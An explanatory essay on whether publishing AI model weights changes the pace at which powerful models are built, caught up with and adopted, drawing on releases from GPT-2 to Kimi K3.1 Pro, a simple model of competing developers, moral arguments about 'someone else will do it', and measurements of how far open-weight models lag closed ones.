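# Whether open release of AI models changes the pace at which powerful models are built

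## What is released, and what "pace" can mean

A finished AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. If a company publishes that file, anyone with enough computing power can run, study and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models.

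People mostly argue about open release in terms of misuse, national advantage, or who should control the technology. They less often ask directly whether publishing weights makes more powerful models arrive sooner or later, or changes little because somebody would have built them anyway. The answer depends on what a developer publishes and on what "pace" means.

### What training produces

A developer starts with a program that defines the model's structure and a large body of data. In the costly first stage, called pretraining, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the data well. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.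 In the second stage, post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding it for finishing programming tasks. Post-training can happen long after pretraining. For example, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

After training, the developer can publish the paper on its methods, the training code, the data and the weights separately. OpenAI released GPT-2 in parts over nine months. In February 2019 it published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the dataset, the training code and the full weights. It released a mid-sized version in May and the full weights in November (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

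A developer can also let people use a model without publishing any of its weights. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. OpenAI later said it did this partly because selling access helped pay for research and because it could adjust access if people found harmful uses.

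An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code come with them. A *closed* model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, if at all. *Open-source* is a stricter and contested term. Nathan Lambert, in *Open Language Models* (2026), reserves it for models released with their weights, training data and code, under licences that add no conditions on use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the licences of many downloadable models do not meet all ten criteria for open-source software.

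Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires any large business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). He credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its materials. The press used terms less carefully, as in Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

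The distinction matters for timing because weights and methods help other developers in different ways. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford University calls the release of weights alone "open distribution", in which a user can run the model but cannot see how the developer made it. A developer who wants to improve the existing model cheaply needs the weights, but one who wants to build a better model from scratch may learn more from a good paper.

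### From GPT-2 to Amazon Ergo

After GPT-2 and GPT-3, the next important release was Meta's LLaMA, in February 2023. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* credits Meta with helping to popularise open-weight language models that year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and Chinese developers have since supplied many of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro online in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of the weights in early November. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, explaining that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4,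 against 55.3 for OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 and 85.3 for Anthropic's current Claude Opus 5.5.

### Three paces

To build a new model at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time), a developer needs computing power ("compute"), methods, data, skilled people, and the money to pay for them. One input can partly substitute for another. For example, in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement of the model, Moonshot AI credits changes to the architecture and better training and data recipes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability.

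Published weights supply only some of these inputs. They save the next developer the cost of pretraining a model of that level, and CSET notes that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) takes far less compute than the initial training. But they don't provide chips or engineers, and CSET adds that many who download weights lack the data or the compute to do much with them.

"Pace" can then mean at least three things:

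- The *pace of building* is how soon a model of a given capability first exists anywhere.
- The *pace of catching up* is how soon other developers reach a capability that one developer already has.
- The *pace of adoption* is how soon people and firms put an existing capability to use.

Kimi K3 shows that a release can affect some of these without affecting others. When Moonshot announced the model, it wrote that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models on the market, so releasing the weights on 27 July did not improve on the best model available. The release did affect adoption. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Scientific American explains that this suits a developer that is short of chips, because other firms' data centres become part of its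 distribution system. In principle, the release also made catching up easier, since any developer whose models were worse than K3 could now start from it.

The release of K3 could still change the pace of building indirectly over the following months. Engineers elsewhere might find a better training method by experimenting on it. Customers might leave the closed models, so the leading companies would have less money to spend on their next model, or those companies might become alarmed and build faster.

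Training a model is also distinct from publishing its weights. Simon Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If K3.1 Pro had come first, training it would have advanced the frontier by the same amount whether or not Moonshot published the weights.

### A difference between two dates

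To say that a release "speeded things up" is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual effect of a release on the pace of building is the difference between two dates, each of them the date on which a model of some fixed capability first exists:

effect = (date without the release) − (date with the release)

Suppose that after a release, a model able to run a month-long research project first exists in March 2028, and that without the release it would have first existed in June 2028. Subtracting the first date from the second shows that the release brought the model forward by three months. A difference of zero would mean that the release had no effect, and a negative difference would mean that it caused a delay. The same subtraction works for catching up and for adoption, using different dates. One release can have a large effect on one pace and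 none on another.

We can observe only one of the two dates. Models improved quickly after LLaMA, but they had been improving quickly before it, so we can't tell from the improvement alone what LLaMA contributed. We also have to specify what "without the release" means, because the answer is different if the developer had offered an API, published the weights a year later, or never trained the model.

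OpenAI was already reasoning this way in 2019. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it defended withholding the weights because this limited how many could do so at first and gave people more time to discuss the consequences. It was therefore claiming only a delay. By May it judged that many organisations could already train something like the mid-sized version, which implies that the two dates were close together, and it published that version. Both judgements concern how soon others would match GPT-2 and have little bearing on how soon someone would build its successor.

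### Four answers

Some people think open release speeds up the building of powerful models. Landay argues that nearly every major advance in the design of modern models came out of published research that others could examine and build on, and Lambert credits openness with much of the AI revolution. Their evidence is about published methods more than weights, and Landay complains that weights alone are not enough.

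Others expect open release to slow the development of powerful models. If customers use free models instead of paid ones, developers earn less, and investors have less reason to fund very expensive research. CSET lists this among the possible drawbacks of open models, and the policy analyst Dean Ball has made a similar argument.

The view that release changes little is the oldest in this debate. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, defended release partly by arguing that others would build such models anyway. OpenAI conceded something similar when it published the full GPT-2, writing that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release."

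Some think that open release affects pace mainly through competition, and that how other developers react to a strong, cheap rival matters more than what they do with the weights. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether it is good. An industry letter in July 2026 welcomed such rivalry because it "spurs innovation". A few days later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), counted 1,324 signatures and summarised the worry as intense competitive pressure combined with the automation of AI research. The employees' letter is about the race in general, though, and open weights are only one possible source of the pressure.

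More than one of these answers can be true of the same release. It could make catching up faster, have no effect on building in the first year, and then slow building in the second year by reducing revenue.

### Where the companies stand

The industry letter was a response to talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard, in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), reported that K3 had prompted this talk among policymakers and rattled investors. Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. In it, 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon were not among them, but all three are named in Microsoft's later copy.

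Most of the letter is about adoption. The signatories want AI in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and they write that American leadership will be "judged not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely the technology spreads. They also defend distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique. They address the pace of building models only with the general claims that competition spurs innovation and that restrictions could drive it overseas.

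Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that they help defenders more than attackers. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

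Amodei is more explicit about pace than the signatories are. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States does, and that distillation can bring its best models to within a few months of the American ones but not past them. In his view, chips determine how fast powerful models are built, distillation helps China catch up faster, and whether Chinese companies then publish their weights is "far less relevant". He gives no figures to support these claims.

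All these parties have money at stake. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. This pattern fits Nvidia and Anthropic, but it fits Google and OpenAI less well because they also sell mostly closed models and still signed the letter, although the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

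The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei opposed a ban even though he conceded that it would shield American AI companies from competition, which is some evidence against the accusation. But a crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic too. The company has accused Chinese developers of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

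## The argument that the models will be built anyway

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but offered only through an API. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists. These members wanted outsiders to be able to study such a model. Others worried that publishing one was dangerous, and the group answered them in a 2021 blog post. People who think that withholding a model achieves little still reason in much the same way.

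### EleutherAI's case

EleutherAI reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The GPT-3 paper had already shown that such a model was possible and, in theory, simple to build. Publishing the paper did more than 99% of the damage that came from releasing GPT-3.
2. Well-funded actors could copy GPT-3 by spending enough money, and were doing so. OpenAI had put its own lead over copies at about six months at best.
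3. A few very dangerous actors would cause nearly all the harm from language models, and nobody could keep the technology from them.
4. Publishing weights would do real good, because researchers without large budgets could then do safety research that requires a large model.
5. So publishing one more model of this size would add little danger and do more good than harm.

The group would not, however, publish a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be capable of.

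The 99% is an unmeasured judgement about every sort of harm, from propaganda to an AI that turns against people. To use it in an argument about pace, we have to read "adds little danger" as "makes the next model arrive only slightly sooner". Some of the premises are stronger on that reading and others are weaker.

### How well the premises hold

GPT-3 was hard to make, even though it was simple to describe. Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, told VentureBeat in 2021 that building such a model was "very, very hard, but not impossible" for a group of smart people with an unreasonable amount of hardware. The processors that Google lent the group would have needed more than two years to train a model of GPT-3's size, so the plan came to depend on machines offered by CoreWeave, a cloud company. By 2022 the largest model EleutherAI had published was GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights to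 GPT-3's 175 billion. The group had argued in a blog post that if volunteers could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could, but its own volunteers had not built one of that size.

The paper was enough for a company with a data centre, but the weights would have been much more useful to universities and small firms, because they lacked hardware. The 99% is therefore believable for companies with data centres but doubtful for the rest. The companies that might build the next frontier model all have data centres, so the premise is more plausible as a claim about the pace of building than about misuse.

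As evidence that others were copying GPT-3, EleutherAI listed six large models from American, Korean and Chinese developers. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so they can't be copies of it. Large companies were already building ever larger models, which arguably supports EleutherAI's conclusion more than copies would. But this also weakens the claim about OpenAI's paper, because perhaps the paper didn't reveal very much either.

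A company that builds its own copy of a model and keeps it private has all it needs to work on a successor, so the secrecy hardly affects the pace of building. It does greatly affect whether small developers can catch up, because they gain nothing from a model that only Google can use.

The argument can also undercut the claimed benefits of release. If someone else would soon have published an equal model, safety researchers would soon have had one to study anyway, and EleutherAI's release did little good for the same reason it did little harm. EleutherAI's case for release therefore depends on others building such models but not publishing them. That was a fair description of the large companies in 2021, so the case survives this objection, but a developer in 2026 who expects three rivals to publish equal weights next month can't make it in the same way.

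### Eventually, just as soon, and by whom

"It will be built anyway" can mean that someone will build the model eventually. This is easy to believe, but we can learn almost nothing about pace from it. A model that would have arrived in 2035 without a release might arrive in 2028 with one, and the claim would still be true.

A release has no effect on pace only if the model would have arrived just as soon without it, which is a much stronger claim than that it would have been built eventually. EleutherAI's own figure doesn't support the stronger claim, since a six-month lead means that everyone else gets there six months later. How much six months matters depends on how fast models improve. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the length of the tasks that closed models can complete now doubles about every five and a half months, so it more than doubles in half a year.

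A different claim is that the model would be built by people who are equally careful. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, denied this in an early email to colleagues, quoted by Willison. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He was thinking of a sudden jump in ability late in development, and he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short run, partly because it helped with recruitment. One could also argue that if only careful developers hold back, careless ones are more likely to get there first. This gives a careful developer a reason to keep building, but not an obvious reason to publish the result.

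### Behind the frontier and at it

EleutherAI's models were far behind the best ones. By the time a developer publishes such a model, several companies have already built a better one. The companies that set the pace learn little from the weights, and the release mainly helps weaker developers catch up.

This argument does not hold for a developer that is ahead. No other developer has shown that such a model is possible, no copies exist, and the wait for another to match it has just begun. Publishing the weights would give every competitor the best available model to build on. EleutherAI seems to have accepted this, since it made an exception for a model of unprecedented size.

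GPT-NeoX-20B was far behind the frontier, but the strongest open-weight models have since closed most of that gap. Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI, says open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A developer four months behind can still argue that others got there first, but it can no longer claim that its weights are useless to the leaders' closest rivals.

### Six developers

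Suppose that one company has a closed model and six other developers are each trying to match it and publish the weights. They work independently, and the time each would take is exponentially distributed with an average of 24 months. This means that a developer who hasn't finished is just as likely to finish in the coming month as in any earlier one. The chance that one developer is still working after t months is e^(−t/24), and the chance that all six are is the sixth power of this, e^(−6t/24). That is the formula for a single developer who takes 24/6 = 4 months on average, so the expected wait for the first open model that matches the closed one is 4 months. With n developers, it is 24/n months.

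| Developers still trying | Expected wait for the first (months) | Added by the latest to drop out (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | – |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 0 | it never comes | no limit |

Each of the six can truthfully say that dropping out alone would change the arrival date of an equally capable open model by less than a month. But if they all continue for that reason, the model arrives in about four months, whereas it would never arrive if they all dropped out.

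The 0.8 months is an average over two outcomes. Five times out of six, another developer would have finished first, and dropping out changes nothing. One time in six, the developer who dropped out would have been first, and it takes another 4.8 months on average for one of the remaining five to finish. This matters because a developer can also decide whether to publish after its model is finished. If it has finished first and keeps the weights private, the expected delay is the full 4.8 months, six times the delay expected at the start.

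These dates concern when an open model matches one that already exists. The frontier advances sooner only if someone then uses the open model to build a better one.

The result also depends partly on the assumption that development times are random. If every developer took exactly 24 months, the first equal would arrive after 24 months whether one developer or all six were trying, and a developer dropping out would change that only if no others were still trying.

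Real developers also watch each other, so their dates are not independent. In October 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote to his board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 before Stability AI or someone else did. He said such a release tends to discourage others from publishing equally strong models and makes it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison reproduced it. If Altman was right, holding back would have made a rival more likely to publish. In the example, if one developer drops out and the other five hurry in response, each might take 20 months on average instead of 24. The expected wait would still be 20/5 = 4 months, so dropping out would not have lengthened it.

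Restraint might also spread. If one developer's refusal persuades two others to join it, three remain and the wait doubles to eight months.

Finally, the six may all depend on the company they are copying. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If the leading company in the example found a way to prevent this, and each of the six then needed 36 months, the wait would rise from four months to six. That one decision by the leader would lengthen the wait more than the withdrawal of any one copier. The same reasoning applies to EleutherAI's argument. If the GPT-3 paper did 99% of the damage, then OpenAI's decision to publish it made an enormous difference, and OpenAI could not have excused that decision by saying that one more publication adds little.

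### A country, and then everyone

Governments also face this argument, on a larger scale. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American officials considered four ways of discouraging companies from using Chinese open-weight models during 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence, or used its powers over supply chains. Security agencies could have issued a warning. The White House could have made American companies that host the models liable for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

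The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived calls to restrict open models. David Sacks objected that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, while others in Washington worried about security. In early August the White House finished a framework for testing new models before release, but it left out open models. A policy adviser told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework would not have suited K3 anyway, because it relies on developers to volunteer. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. According to Reuters in *Trump administration weighs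 forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials in November were considering a milder step, which would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites.

None of these measures would stop a Chinese developer from building or publishing a model. They target American use, so they would mainly affect the pace of adoption, but *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that a full ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights. The measures could slow building only indirectly, for instance by taking customers away from Moonshot.

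The claim that others will build the models anyway is more relevant to a different policy, US restrictions on releases by American developers. The industry letter of July 2026 warned that such restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Mozilla signed the letter, so its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, is hardly neutral, but he correctly pointed out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that most developers of frontier-class open weights are beyond the US government's reach.

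The effect of an American ban on publication depends on how many of the six developers are American. If three were American and three Chinese, the ban would raise the expected wait for the first open model of equal capability from four months to eight. The wait would double even though China was going to publish anyway. If only one of the six were American, the wait would grow from 4 months to 4.8. The second case is probably closer to the truth. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most heavily used models on the OpenRouter marketplace had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Usage isn't the same as capability, but it suggests that the United States could not delay open models much by banning its own developers from publishing.

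The two countries' developers are not independent either. If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, when Chinese developers build powerful models depends partly on what American companies let their customers do with closed models. American policy on distillation could then affect that timing more than American policy on releasing weights.

*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say that American restrictions would not halt China's progress. They may well be right, but this leaves open whether restrictions would slow it.

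The argument that someone else will build the models anyway doesn't apply to the world as a whole, because there is no one else. *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' letter, addresses the question at this scale. Willison noted that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both men's companies went on building models, which doesn't contradict their signing the letter, because someone can believe that stopping alone would change little and still want an agreement that stops everybody.

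Such an agreement has to cover everyone who could build the model. If the six developers agree to stop but a seventh carries on unnoticed, the model still gets built, after an expected wait of 24 months instead of four. The number of possible developers also grows as training becomes cheaper. VentureBeat reported an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a well-known image-recognition test had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that rate, a model needs an eighth of the original compute after four years. An agreement among a handful of companies might work for the newest models, but keeping a model unbuilt as it ages would require more and more people to agree.

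### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about this excuse since at least the 1970s. Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George thinks nobody should do such work, but if he refuses, another chemist will take the job. Williams asks whether it would be wrong for George to accept.

This argument is hard to answer under many moral theories, and hardest under consequentialism, which judges an act by the difference it makes to the outcome. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes cases where enough acts of the same kind together have bad results, but consequentialism can't condemn any one of them because each seems to make no difference.

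One reply is that people miscount the effects of their own acts. Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a single bean from each of a hundred villagers. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the thefts leave every villager without lunch. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that Glover concluded we should hold each bandit responsible for a share of the harm. Kagan and others add that an act that will probably change nothing may have a small chance of changing the outcome, and that we should multiply that chance by what is at stake. This reasoning fits the six developers well. A developer who drops out has a one in six chance of delaying the open equal by 4.8 months, which is an expected delay of 0.8 months. If early arrival is very bad, that may be reason enough to drop out.

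The reply fails for George. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) distinguishes acts with tiny effects from acts that are *pre-empted*, where someone else would do much the same thing if the first person did not. George's work might have a huge effect, but whether he does it makes no difference, because the example assumes that the other chemist would certainly replace him. Releasing a model can also be a large act that is pre-empted. If five rivals speed up to fill the gap, holding back has an expected effect of exactly zero.

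That kind of certainty is rare, though. Venkatesh discusses a household that cuts its carbon emissions, only for others to burn some of the fuel it saved. He thinks total emissions probably still fall, though by less than the household's cut, and that slower emissions may reduce harm even if people eventually burn all the fuel. Delaying a model's release may likewise reduce harm even if someone else eventually publishes a similar one. A developer who says "someone else will publish it" has usually shown that the delay would be short, but talks as if there would be no delay.

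The six developers may still seem to be doing something wrong together, whatever each of them contributes. On this view, a developer should consider the difference they all make together, not only its own. Venkatesh compares the case to the clothing industry, where a factory that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival. He suspects the solution is political and collective.

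Richard Chappell gives a good answer to this argument in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020). If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, he writes, then that person's refusal to take part achieves nothing, and the others are at fault. This is a problem for a moral theory only if people who all follow it bring about a result they all reject. We should therefore consider the people who would hold back if morality required it, and ask what they could achieve as a group.

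Suppose that three of the six developers are open to persuasion and the other three will publish no matter what. Together, the first three can delay an equally capable open model by four months, so they should weigh that delay, rather than 0.8 months, against the good their releases would do. But if the other three would speed up enough to make up the difference, the first three cannot change the timing even by acting together, and the excuse is sound. Whether the excuse holds therefore depends on facts about the rivals, which the developer offering it has an obvious motive to get wrong.

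Asking "what if everyone did it?" is less useful than it sounds because, as Glover objected, the answer depends on how one describes the act. Frontier models would be open to all if everyone published every model. But if everyone published only models that others had already surpassed, which is closer to what EleutherAI did, frontier models would stay closed and the rest of the field would catch up more easily.

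### How Leahy's view changed

In 2021 Leahy told VentureBeat that the spread of models like GPT-3 was part of an inevitable trend that would continue whether or not EleutherAI released anything. He also expected that whoever had the biggest computer would build the best model. He said he wished this weren't so, but "there isn't really anything that can be done about it."

Leahy later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and by November 2024 he had turned against this way of thinking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, the interviewer suggested that others would build AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) if the careful companies did not. Leahy replied that this is the main argument of the people creating the danger. He granted that racing may be rational for each of them, given their incentives, but he thought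 a company head who really wanted out of the race would ask governments, newspapers and unions for help in stopping everyone at once. He also said there was reason to discount what such people say about their own situation, because anyone who cared enough about the risk to stop would already have left the company.

Leahy's view of published weights also changed. In 2021 EleutherAI said that nearly all the damage came from the knowledge that GPT-3 was possible. In 2024 Leahy said that Llama 3, one of Meta's open-weight models, made AGI easier to build than Llama 2 had, and that a lucky group of hackers with a few consumer graphics cards might already be able to build it. According to a commenter in *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, Leahy's reasoning is that if AGI mostly requires the right *scaffolding*, meaning software around a model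 that lets it plan and use tools, then free weights let far more people experiment with it.

Leahy thought it more likely that one of the large companies would get there first with a gigantic training run. The evidence so far favours that view, since the four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's comparison of September 2026 were all closed.

Leahy's position changed partly because circumstances did. EleutherAI's argument in 2021 relied on the judgement that models the size of GPT-3 were not dangerous enough to end the world, and by 2024 Leahy thought that much more dangerous ones were close. But he also stopped treating their development as inevitable. He is now the US executive director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for policies against superintelligent AI, and on the Modern CTO podcast in 2026 he discussed why banning superintelligence outright might be the safest path. EleutherAI,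 by contrast, signed the industry's July letter against restricting open weights.

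## How soon others match a closed model, and how they do it

The argument that somebody else will build a model anyway holds only if others soon match a model that one company withholds. The record of how long this takes begins with GPT-2.

### Three withheld models and their copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full weights. Six months later, on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had already built, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI's paper described. Their model predicted most of the texts they tried about as well as OpenAI's did. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights less than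 three months later.

GPT-3 took longer to match. Rival companies needed 12 to 15 months, and the public waited about two years for a comparable model. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. A year later the South Korean company Naver announced a larger model for Korean, and in August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs began selling access to one slightly larger than GPT-3, but neither published its weights. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 and reported that it was about as capable as GPT-3, though only researchers who applied could get the largest version. BLOOM, built by an international project of about a thousand researchers, followed in July 2022, and anyone could download it. By then Google had described PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3.

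The third case is AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited the number of jobs per day and prohibited commercial use. Chai Discovery, a start-up, published the weights of its model Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the paper. The company reported that Chai-1 had a 77% success rate on a standard test of placing drug-like molecules on proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released its code on 11 November and offered academics the weights on request. Six days later, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 with its training code, under a licence that allowed commercial use. They reported that it was about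 as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

Others copied all three models, taking between four months and two years. Cost explains much of the difference, because a start-up, or two graduates with cloud credits, could afford to train something like AlphaFold 3 or GPT-2 but not something like GPT-3. The copiers had a detailed paper to work from in every case (the researcher Ben Cottier has tried to estimate how much this saved those who copied GPT-3). We therefore can't tell from these three cases how long copying takes when a company keeps its methods secret too.

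GPT-4 is a better test of that. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained. According to Epoch AI, the first open-weight model to match it was DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months later. GPT-4 was matched faster than GPT-3, even though OpenAI had revealed much less about it. But far more money and many more researchers had entered the field by then, so secrecy may still have slowed the copiers.

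In April 2026, Anthropic withheld even more. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models with similar abilities had arrived. Its example was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had announced on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

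### Reading a lag off an index

Individual cases like these involve a judgement about when a copy is good enough. To measure the lag more systematically, researchers need a common scale for models released years apart. They combine many tests into one index, because new models soon score close to 100% on any single test.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, borrows its method from school examinations. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

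chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. On its published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In its spring 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

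To measure the lag from scores, one plots them against release dates, draws a line through the best closed model at each date and another through the best open-weight model, and takes the horizontal distance between the lines. The result can depend on which closed model one counts from. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). K2.6 was eight months behind counting from GPT-5, or five counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

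The scores are also uncertain by several points, so K2.6 might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro. To account for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time on a random resample of the test results. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

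The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag from the release of the first public closed model to match or exceed the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so the average over all days is longer than the average over release days.

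All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open model, not how long a new closed model will stay ahead. On 3 December, the best closed model on Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can know how long that gap will take to close until an open model reaches 368.

### Two months or eight

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI put the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months. It described this as slightly larger than before, but it had changed its method,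 and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

Raschka's figures for individual releases mostly fall in the same range. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026, which puts it about three months behind the best Chinese one.

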